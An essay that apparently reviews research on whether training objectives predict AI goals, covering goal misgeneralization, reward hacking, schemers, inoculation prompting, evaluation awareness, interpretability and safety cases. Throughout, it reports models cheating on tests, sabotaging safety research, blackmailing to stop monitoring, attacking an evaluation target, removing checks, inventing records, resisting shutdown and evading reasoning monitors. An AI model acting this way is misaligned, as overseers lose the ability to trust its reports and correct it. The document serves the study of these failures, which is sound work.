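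Bayes' rule shows why a request for flawed code could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 99% chance of being helpful. A malicious character inserts a security flaw half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 1% of the time. One flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for the flaw and either character would have supplied it, the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support treating training as exactly this kind of updating.

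They also cite other researchers' finding that a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o strongly affected how much misaligned behaviour such training produced. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This supports the idea that training drew on a kind of character the network already represented. An analyst who considered only what the training examples rewarded would have had little reason to expect it.

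Much of the other evidence is weaker. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour as evidence for their account, such as when a Claude model running a vending machine business said it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When a model does something no person would do, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to portray a human-like character but lacks the ability. This may be true, but an account is hard to refute if it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and explains any other behaviour by the network's lack of ability. A better test would use a task the network can clearly do and check whether the network ever departs from what its character would do.

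Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a chatbot's goals belong to the Assistant. The possibilities range from a network that is only a simulator, with no goals of its own, to one that has alien goals and plays the Assistant to further them. As of February 2026, they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they expected that even more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character.

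They also describe a case between the extremes, in which developers train a chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to judge which character each user would find most engaging, then play that character. None of the characters would need to care how long the conversation lasts. Asking what each character wanted would tell a tester nothing about this goal, but the tester could detect it by scoring how well the length of conversations predicts the network's choices.

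## What does a training objective tell us about a network's goals?

If developers train a chatbot to keep users talking, people may assume that it wants long conversations. In general, the reasoning is that engineers trained a network to maximise a reward R, so it wants R. This inference combines three claims:

1. Training produces a network that scores well on R.
2. A network that scores well on R has a goal.
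3. That goal is R.

The first claim is often true on the training distribution, although training can stop short of the best solution. The other two don't follow from a high score, and each needs separate support.

### Purposes and goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because someone chose its design for that, but it has no goal. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares moves qualifies, while image classifiers generally don't. Whether a network qualifies depends on its internal workings, since a large table of good responses could produce the same behaviour as a search. This test is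 stricter than Dennett's intentional stance, which requires only that attributing a goal helps to predict behaviour.

If training produces a network that searches, there are two objectives. Training uses the base objective to select weights, and the network uses the mesa-objective to select its actions ("mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"). Engineers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find. Once training ends, only the mesa-objective affects what the network does.

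Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first goes to a door and the second to a red object. The reward was exactly what the designers intended, so the red-seeking agent is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call an inner alignment problem, a mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective. They call a mismatch between the designers' intentions and the base objective an outer alignment problem.

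*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards in training. In the maze, this set includes both reaching doors and reaching red things. The paper assumes that an agent learns some goal from the set, and proves that in a new situation where the agent can choose whether to shut down, it is likely to avoid shutting down. An analyst could in principle work out the set from the objective and the training distribution. But the likelihood of each goal depends on the inductive bias of training, so a proof of this kind is only as reliable as its assumption about that bias.

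Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. But people value other things too, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, but it shows that a selection process can produce an optimiser whose objective differs from what it was selected for.

### The agent that ran past the coin

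In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced such a mismatch in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

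"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal other than the one the reward was meant to instil. An agent that gets stuck or dies has instead lost its competence. The paper makes this distinction precise with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the system earns little reward but its behaviour is more probable under the agent description than under the device description. On artificial paths in a small grid world, the method gave paths to the wrong square a probability of over 99.9% of coming from an agent, and gave randomly wandering paths about 7%.

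How often the agent collects the coin is weak evidence of its goal, because an agent running to the right hits many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced the agent's behavior.

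Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The training objective helps explain both results, because running to the end is no longer the best strategy once the coin is sometimes elsewhere. But this explanation doesn't always work. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always somewhere in a region near the top right corner. The agents kept heading for the corner even when the region was so large that they could miss the cheese by going there.

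Two other experiments involved different kinds of mistaken goal. In one, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although preferring colour to shape had earned it no extra reward in training. In the other, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In later mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though it didn't need them all. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

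It's also unclear what the CoinRun agent had learned to seek. Moving right and moving to the wall would have earned the same reward in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the same network had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the part that chose actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and didn't discernibly change when a coin was visible. If the agent had been acting on the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall. Training on one reward had therefore produced two inconsistent substitutes for the coin in the same network, moving right in its choice of actions and reaching the wall in its estimates of reward.

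### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is a mistake to think of reward as a goal in the first place. In the simplest form of the training he considers, a network in situation s takes action a with probability π(a | s), and training then changes the weights by

h × R × (slope of log π(a | s)),

where h is the learning rate and R is the reward that followed. For example, suppose a robot has one weight, w, and picks up a piece of litter with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, the probability is 50% and the slope is 0.5. If the robot picks up the litter and earns a reward of 1, then with h = 0.4 the weight rises to 0.2 and the probability to about 55%. The reward determines how much the weight changes, but the robot never receives it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the robot to represent it.

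Turner describes reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for picking up litter, and it did so because it recognised the litter, training strengthens that recognition and the response to it. If the robot later discovers that its trainer gives rewards by pressing a button, Turner thinks it has no reason to press the button itself unless training has already reinforced thoughts about getting reward. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons instead of litter.

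Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, which might involve pressing a button that delivers reward. But these theorems assume that the agent receives information about every rewarding state, and Turner points out that a real agent will never try most of its possible actions.

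Turner's argument is convincing as a criticism of the claim that reward is a goal by definition, but less certain as a prediction. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a program that estimates the reward each plan would bring, then chooses the plan with the highest estimate, is designed to pursue estimated reward. Turner restricts his argument to methods without this kind of planning, and says he hasn't analysed reward training that starts from a language model. That case matters most for current systems. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before it earns its first reward, so it may already have thoughts about reward that further training can reinforce.

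### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If the training objective doesn't determine a network's goals, an analyst might try to infer them from its behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early work on it in 2000. They already knew that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which actions are best, and if every outcome has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Observing the agent in more situations removes some of the ambiguity. For example, if an agent heads for red doors, mazes with blue doors would help the analyst tell whether it seeks doors or red things.

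But this works only if the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents that may be irrational. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Suppose two agents can choose tea or coffee:

- The rational agent gets 1 from tea and −1 from coffee, picks the higher number and drinks tea.
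- The anti-rational agent gets −1 from tea and 1 from coffee, picks the lower number and drinks tea.

The same is true of more complicated behaviour. Let p(R) be the behaviour that planner p produces for reward R, and let −p be the planner that does for R whatever p would do for −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

An agent that maximises a reward behaves identically, in every possible situation, to an agent that has the opposite reward and minimises it. The two agents want opposite things, but no experiment on their behaviour can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because the planner, the process that turns a reward into actions, could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway.

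"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goals. An agent that maximises a reward behaves the same way as one that minimises the negative of that reward. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as that the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and always takes the largest immediate reward. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains little more, though this holds only for what the paper calls reasonable programming languages. The paper concludes that inferring what people want requires assumptions about rationality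 or values that observation can't provide.

The anti-rational explanation is harmless to someone who only wants to predict a network, because it leads to the same predictions. It would matter to someone who wanted to satisfy the network's goals, or to know how it would behave if its planning became more rational. The more practical problem is that a network's goal may lead to good behaviour in every test but not in some later situation. Testers can rule out particular goals by choosing situations in which different goals lead to different actions, but they have to think of those situations first.

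### Why training might favour pursuing the score

A better argument for expecting a network to pursue reward is that training favours whatever earns the most reward. Suppose a chatbot trains on thousands of programming tasks, and in 5% of them the tests contain mistakes, so only a cheating program can pass. A model whose goal is to write working code gets no reward on these tasks, while a model whose goal is a high score gets full marks.

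Imagine the two motives as competitors, and suppose that each training step multiplies a motive's weight by exp(0.1 × its average reward). The average rewards differ by 0.05, so after 2,000 steps the odds in favour of wanting a high score have grown by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Even if the odds started at 1 to 1,000, they're now about 22 to 1. If all the tests had been sound, the odds would not have changed. (Gradient descent doesn't literally work this way, and the numbers are invented.)

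Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. In the red-door mazes, for example, it favours reaching red things just as strongly. This is correct as long as the two always occur together in training. But the more varied the training, the fewer things always accompany reward. Recognising litter helps with collecting litter but not with writing code, whereas trying to score well could help with both. Turner acknowledges that a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-based thinking in this way.

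Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds a reason based on simplicity. Pursuing the score is a single goal that applies everywhere, and training may strengthen widely applicable patterns of thought more often than narrow ones. Anders, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, considers models that seek reward on the current episode the most likely result of reward training, but says that the outcome isn't obvious. (An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, such as one attempt at a task.)

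However, a model could earn the extra 5% without wanting a high score if it had a habit of writing the expected answers directly into the program whenever the tests look impossible. The selection argument shows that training favours cheating on these tasks, but not which motive the model will have for cheating.

### Three kinds of motive

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to organise these possibilities. It is a way to work out which of the patterns of thought that might drive a network's actions would survive training because of their own effects during it. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, sets out the causal chain. A pattern leads to actions that earn reward, and the reward causes training to strengthen the pattern. The pattern then influences the trained network in use, which may have further consequences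 such as long-term power.

The model identifies three main kinds of motive that can all produce the behaviour training favours most:

- Fitness-seekers want to influence the finished model, or want something that leads directly to this, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that such influence would make possible, such as power in the long run, and earn reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together earn a high reward, such as writing in the expected answers and flattering the user.

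A schemer, a model that seeks reward and a kludge would all cheat on the faulty tests, but they would behave differently in new situations. Suppose a deployed model gets a chance to switch off the system that monitors it. A schemer would do so if it expected to get away with it and gain power. A model that seeks reward would do so if it expected a better score on its current task. A kludge would be less likely to try, because its motives suit the situations it met in training and might not lead it to a competent plan in such an unfamiliar one.

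Redwood Research divides fitness-seekers further, according to what exactly they seek. Many training methods reinforce each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent can get a reward of 1 now or 1.05 one step later. An agent that wants the highest total reward for the episode will wait. An agent that wants the highest discounted return from its current action will take the 1, because the later reward is worth only 0.945. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, as is usual for language models, the two agents behave the same way. A third kind of agent wants its way of thinking to survive into the finished model, and will give up reward if necessary.

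Which kind of motive emerges depends on the inductive bias of training. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, namely that reward is worth pursuing only because it serves some other goal. This step may fade if training never uses it. But almost any long-term goal could make a model a schemer, so there are many ways to become one.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Fitness-seekers and schemers would have reasons to study a scorer, and so would a model that had merely learned in training that studying scorers leads to higher reward.

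The behavioural selection model describes what would survive ideal selection, so it shares the weaknesses of other predictions based on an optimum. Its follow-up says that this account leaves out the effects of an AI model reflecting on its own motives, which might matter most. AI models that communicate with one another and retain memories might also acquire motives after training, much as people acquire them from their culture.

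### The same reward with different instructions

Developers can change what a model learns from a reward without changing the reward. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for passing programming tests that were easy to cheat. The models learned to cheat, and they also behaved worse in other ways, such as sabotaging research on AI safety. When an instruction during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

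Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted to the model at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. These included whether the model would try to stop a new monitoring system, for example by blackmail, and whether it would falsely accuse a colleague of breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat without the instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. With the instruction, models scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

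Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude to cheating before the reward training. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. The opinions the model expressed were a poor guide to how the reward would change it.

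The instruction may also do less than these results suggest. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction in each example to be malicious and evil. The resulting models still misbehaved under other instructions, including a harmless one. So the instruction may sometimes confine the bad behaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it.

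*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to training models on examples instead of rewards. It found that the more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it worked. This fits the Bayesian account of how training selects a character, in which misbehaviour on request is weak evidence of malice.

We can't predict the difference in wider behaviour from the optimum, even though adding an instruction changes the training distribution and therefore, strictly speaking, the training objective. An optimal model would cheat on the training tasks with or without the instruction, and neither version of the training includes blackmail. The difference must come from how the network generalises.

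### Does text prediction reward steering the text?

A text predictor might seem to have a reason to make later text easier to predict. Suppose a certain opening in the training text leads to A or B with equal probability. After A, the next word is always the same, but after B it's equally likely to be any of eight words. A model that could steer the text towards A would make fewer errors.

However, training on existing text gives the model no such opportunity. The words are fixed, and after each prediction the model is given the actual next word. The lowest possible loss over the two words is log 2 + ½ log 8, or about 1.73. If the model raises its probability for A from 50% to 90%, B still follows the opening half the time, so the loss on the second word stays the same. The loss on the first word rises, bringing the total to about 2.24. If training instead scored the model on predicting its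 own text, the model could reduce its loss to zero by always choosing A.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes text prediction as "consequence-blind", because the objective gives a model no incentive to consider the effects of its predictions. People may mean any of three things when they call a model myopic, or short-sighted, and consequence-blindness is the only one that applies to the objective of text prediction.

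Myopia can also mean that a model doesn't think about the future. The objective doesn't encourage this kind of myopia, because predicting the next move in a chess game may require working out how the opponent would respond. In another sense, a model is myopic if it processes each word only to predict the next one accurately. Transformers aren't myopic in this sense, because training adjusts their processing of each word partly to improve later predictions. For example, a transformer can retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as it reads the name, even if the next word is obviously "is". If its capacity is limited, it may give up a little accuracy on one word to do better on later ones.

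The post also describes informal experiments at the company Conjecture, in which researchers prevented training from adjusting the processing of earlier words to help with later ones. This reduced performance only slightly in a model with 117 million weights, but more in larger models, which had up to 1.5 billion. The researchers didn't publish figures, and the post cautions against treating the results as strong evidence.

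The argument for consequence-blindness is weaker when the training text includes the output of language models, since a model's forecasts may then be related to the text it has to predict. The argument doesn't apply to reward training on answers the model writes itself. The first words of an answer affect the rest of it and therefore the reward, so training encourages the model to steer its answer towards a high score.

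Consequence-blindness also doesn't make what a model writes harmless, since predicting a text accurately may require writing the plans of a power-seeking character, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the network's own goals. Suppose a network forecast honestly on human text but steered whenever it recognised that it was continuing its own. Training on human text wouldn't penalise it, because its loss there would be the same as that of a network that never steered, though text prediction also gives no reason to expect such a network.

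## Can prediction from the objective replace inspection of the internals in safety work?

Training loss would not reveal a network that predicts human text accurately but steers its own output. Anyone who wants to deploy a model has to show that faults of this kind are unlikely or would do little damage. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power make this sort of argument in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

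The context matters because a model may be safe enough for summarising letters but not for running a hospital's computers. A safety case also doesn't have to be a proof. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, thinks a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world is probably infeasible. It wants an argument others can check, ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Prediction from the training objective can support part of such an argument, but it can't rule out rare behaviour, so it can't replace testing and inspection.

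### Which claims the objective can support

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan for one of them, Apollo Research, which will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
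- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

The first claim is about the training objective, so an analyst can begin to check it before the model exists. For example, the analyst can look for faulty tests, which reward cheating, and warn the developers to repair or remove them.

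To confirm the claim, the analyst needs to know the reward actually used in training, which may differ from the one the developers planned. Developers try to hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade it, since a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention might learn only to stop writing it down. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns a failure of this precaution, in which graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some of the reward training for recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. An analyst who relied on the planned reward would not have known to investigate them.

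Even if the first claim is true, the second and third don't follow from it. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin although nothing in its reward favoured doing so. Two training runs with identical incentives can also produce models that behave differently on unusual inputs.

The training objective is more useful for warning of a problem than for ruling one out. If training rewarded cheating, the safety case has to include an explanation of why the model won't cheat in use. Showing that training didn't reward cheating removes one reason to expect it, but others remain.

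### One failure in a million

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a harmful one, and it gives a harmful answer to one input in a million. Its average reward is 0.999999, compared with 1 for a model that never fails. If users send it 10 million similar requests a day, it gives about ten harmful answers a day.

If a model answers harmfully on one input in a million, training may never correct the fault. A run that draws a million inputs at random has a 37% chance of missing all the bad ones, and then the reward has no direct effect on them. Making the penalty 1,000 times larger wouldn't help in that case, because the model would never incur it. Random testing can easily miss the fault too, since testers would need about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

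Even a model that reaches the optimum of its training objective may sometimes fail. Suppose a model is trained to maximize reward, with a penalty of weight β = 0.1 for drifting from the original model. If the original model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and that answer earns 1 less reward than the acceptable one, the optimal model still gives the harmful answer about once in 2.2 million attempts. With β at 0.05, it does so about once in 48 billion.

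A safety case needs limits on rare behaviour, but these limits hold only for a perfectly trained model on the training prompts. At β = 0.1, a model that gave the harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts would fail over 200 times as often as the optimal model, yet score only about 0.00004 lower on the objective. Nobody can establish that a large model is this close to the optimum, so a safety case can't assume the optimal model's failure rate.

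Some failures depend on a condition that rarely or never occurs in training. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only under a particular condition, and the behaviour has survived later safety training. If the condition never occurs in that later training, a model with the fault and a model without it can earn the same reward.

### Behavioural tests and models that recognise them

Developers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three kinds of behavioural evidence. The company runs fixed sets of tests for known faults, watches models during training and real work, and gives AI auditors considerable computing power to search for new faults. An auditor can change the task or its surroundings, see what the model does, and adapt its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing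 checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

A search like this can find a one-in-a-million failure much faster than random sampling. But it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use, and a search that finds nothing may have covered the wrong places. One way to combine the two approaches is to use the objective to choose where to start searching. If a model was rewarded for passing tests, auditors can begin with tasks where the tests are wrong.

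All behavioural evidence is weaker if models recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The Decoder reports a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers showed that this recognition lowered rates of scheming. The problem seems to be growing. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

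Passing safety tests can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers give a model a 10% chance of being prone to sabotage, and that a prone model sabotages 20% of the tasks that allow it. If the model can't recognise tests and passes 50 of them, the chance that it is prone drops to about one in 630,000. Now suppose a prone model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those. It then sabotages only 1% of tests overall and has a 61% chance of passing all 50, so after the same clean record, the chance that the model is prone is still about 6%.

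The effect sometimes runs the other way. OpenAI studied whether models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often engaged in "metagaming", or adjusting their behaviour to the apparent purpose of a test, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that part of the reason is how the model interprets the test's purpose. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

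A test may be better at ranking models than at measuring how often any of them will misbehave. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol has a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This comparison is useful, but a safety case also has to show that the risk in those other models was acceptable.

The training objective can't repair this weakness, because a model that behaves well only in artificial environments can still earn full reward in them.

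### The argument for looking inside

If two models behave identically in every test, any difference between them must be in their internals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for inspecting those internals in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit because a deceitful model would hide its deceit. Testing for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers have some value but nobody would rely on them.

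Amodei was also dissatisfied with arguments from training. Theorists have long argued that training might favour deceit or power-seeking. Some people find these arguments thoroughly compelling and others find them laughable, and Amodei could sympathise with both. He argued that without a way to catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, the two sides have little evidence that could settle the matter.

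Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, might supply that evidence. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to ideas people can name. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers have also traced how features activate one another. When a user asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce the answer "Austin".

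In 2025, Amodei wrote that he hoped for something like a medical scan of a model that would very probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on this being possible within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

### A search for a hidden objective

The most direct test of this hope is an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked others to find it. In 2025, Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In his summary, Wiblin credits Sam Marks of Anthropic with running competitions to find secret objectives and says that the teams with sparse autoencoders won. Amodei describes what appears to be the same work, in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in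 a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

This is good evidence that inspection can help find a fault that someone has reason to suspect. It is weaker evidence for a safety case, where the usual claim is that the model has no serious fault. The searchers knew the model had a fault, so they could keep going until they found it. With an ordinary model, they would have to decide when to stop, and to do that they would need to know how often a search like theirs misses something.

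The hidden objective came from training, so the training data should also contain signs of it. Someone with complete training records might find such a fault without inspecting the network's internals. That wouldn't work for a goal that no one intended and that the reward didn't specifically favour, the case where inspection would be most valuable.

### Doubts inside the field

Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide strong guarantees. He told Wiblin that he used to think it had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium one. He thinks models are too complicated and messy for anyone to establish that a given model isn't deceptive. As Wiblin put it, even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda doesn't expect any other method to provide strong guarantees either, so he recommends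 using several imperfect ones together.

He also warned that researchers can misread what they find. In one well-known experiment, researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even gave directions there when asked how to reach the tower. Later work suggested that they had added a signal for Rome strong enough to drown out Paris, rather than replacing one stored fact with another, as it had seemed. If a user said that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. The difference would matter a great deal in a safety case, because a company might think it had deleted dangerous knowledge when it had only masked it.

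*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), describes what researchers in the field think it still lacks. Reverse engineering a network takes three steps: dividing it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Problems begin with the first step, because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and the methods for finding better parts lack a solid theoretical basis. Probes detect correlations and may miss what causes the behaviour. A safety case most needs predictions of what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the goals the field has yet to reach.

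Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network's weights can be explained briefly. That doubt applies here too, but safety work doesn't need to explain everything a network does. If deception has a common mechanism, which is an empirical question, a reliable account of when a model deceives its users would be enough for many purposes.

Partial methods are already useful. According to Wiblin's summary, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the requests used tricks that got past the model's usual refusals. The probes take little enough compute to run on every request. But the rarity of some failures is a problem here too. Suppose ten of 10 million daily requests are harmful, and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second check, but not if a person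 has to read them all.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning is a better place to look than its weights or its objective. In one experiment, models resisted being shut down while working on mathematics problems, and people took this as a sign of self-preservation. One of Nanda's colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found concern about leaving the problems unfinished. The models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown was more important.

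### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, has proposed a way to use a network's weights without first working out what every part of the network means. Its method, called a heuristic argument, estimates from the weights how the network's outputs should vary, without having to cover every case as a proof does or relying on randomly drawn cases as testing does. It treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to, and anyone who finds such a reason can revise the estimate.

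For example, suppose a unit in a toy network computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the network does something harmful whenever the result exceeds 25. Each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the result is

3² + 4² = 25,

so its standard deviation is 5. The network fails only when the result is more than five standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. A tester who tried a million random inputs would probably see no failures and could say little about the true rate. The calculation gives an estimate immediately, and it doesn't require anyone to know what x₁ and x₂ stand for.

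The estimate is only as good as the presumption of independence. Suppose someone then notices that both inputs depend on the same earlier unit, and that their correlation is 0.5. The variance becomes

3² + 4² + 2 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 37,

and the harmful result is now only about 4.1 standard deviations above average. It happens about once in 50,000 inputs, roughly 70 times as often as the first estimate suggested.

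In a real network, training adjusts billions of weights together on the same data, so correlations are everywhere. The hard part is finding the ones that affect the answer. A heuristic argument also needs a distribution of inputs, just as the training objective does. If that distribution leaves out the condition that triggers a hidden behaviour, the estimate will miss the behaviour.

The approach is attractive for safety cases because it tries to estimate the probability of a rare failure, which the average loss doesn't show. Like an objective-level explanation, it predicts what a network will do without describing its mechanism in human terms. But it starts from the weights that training produced, as inspection of the internals does, so it doesn't have to assume that training reached the optimum.

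### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

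Much of OpenAI's proposal for safer training concerns the training objective. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding models that exploit loopholes in a task, to check their training data with both AI agents and people, and to penalise attempts to hack the test environment. OpenAI also says that graders should not see a model's reasoning. The reasoning behind these measures is that the reward is a cause of misbehaviour that developers can find and remove in advance.

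The remaining measures are there in case this isn't enough. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set levels at which training or release must stop. It recommends isolating models from other systems, monitoring them live, and keeping records of their actions that nobody can alter. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote a safety case would also have to write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and any of the senior reviewers could veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by removing parts of the training or sampling the model's behaviour again. These experiments could show whether a particular reward produced the behaviour, which nobody can learn from the reward alone.

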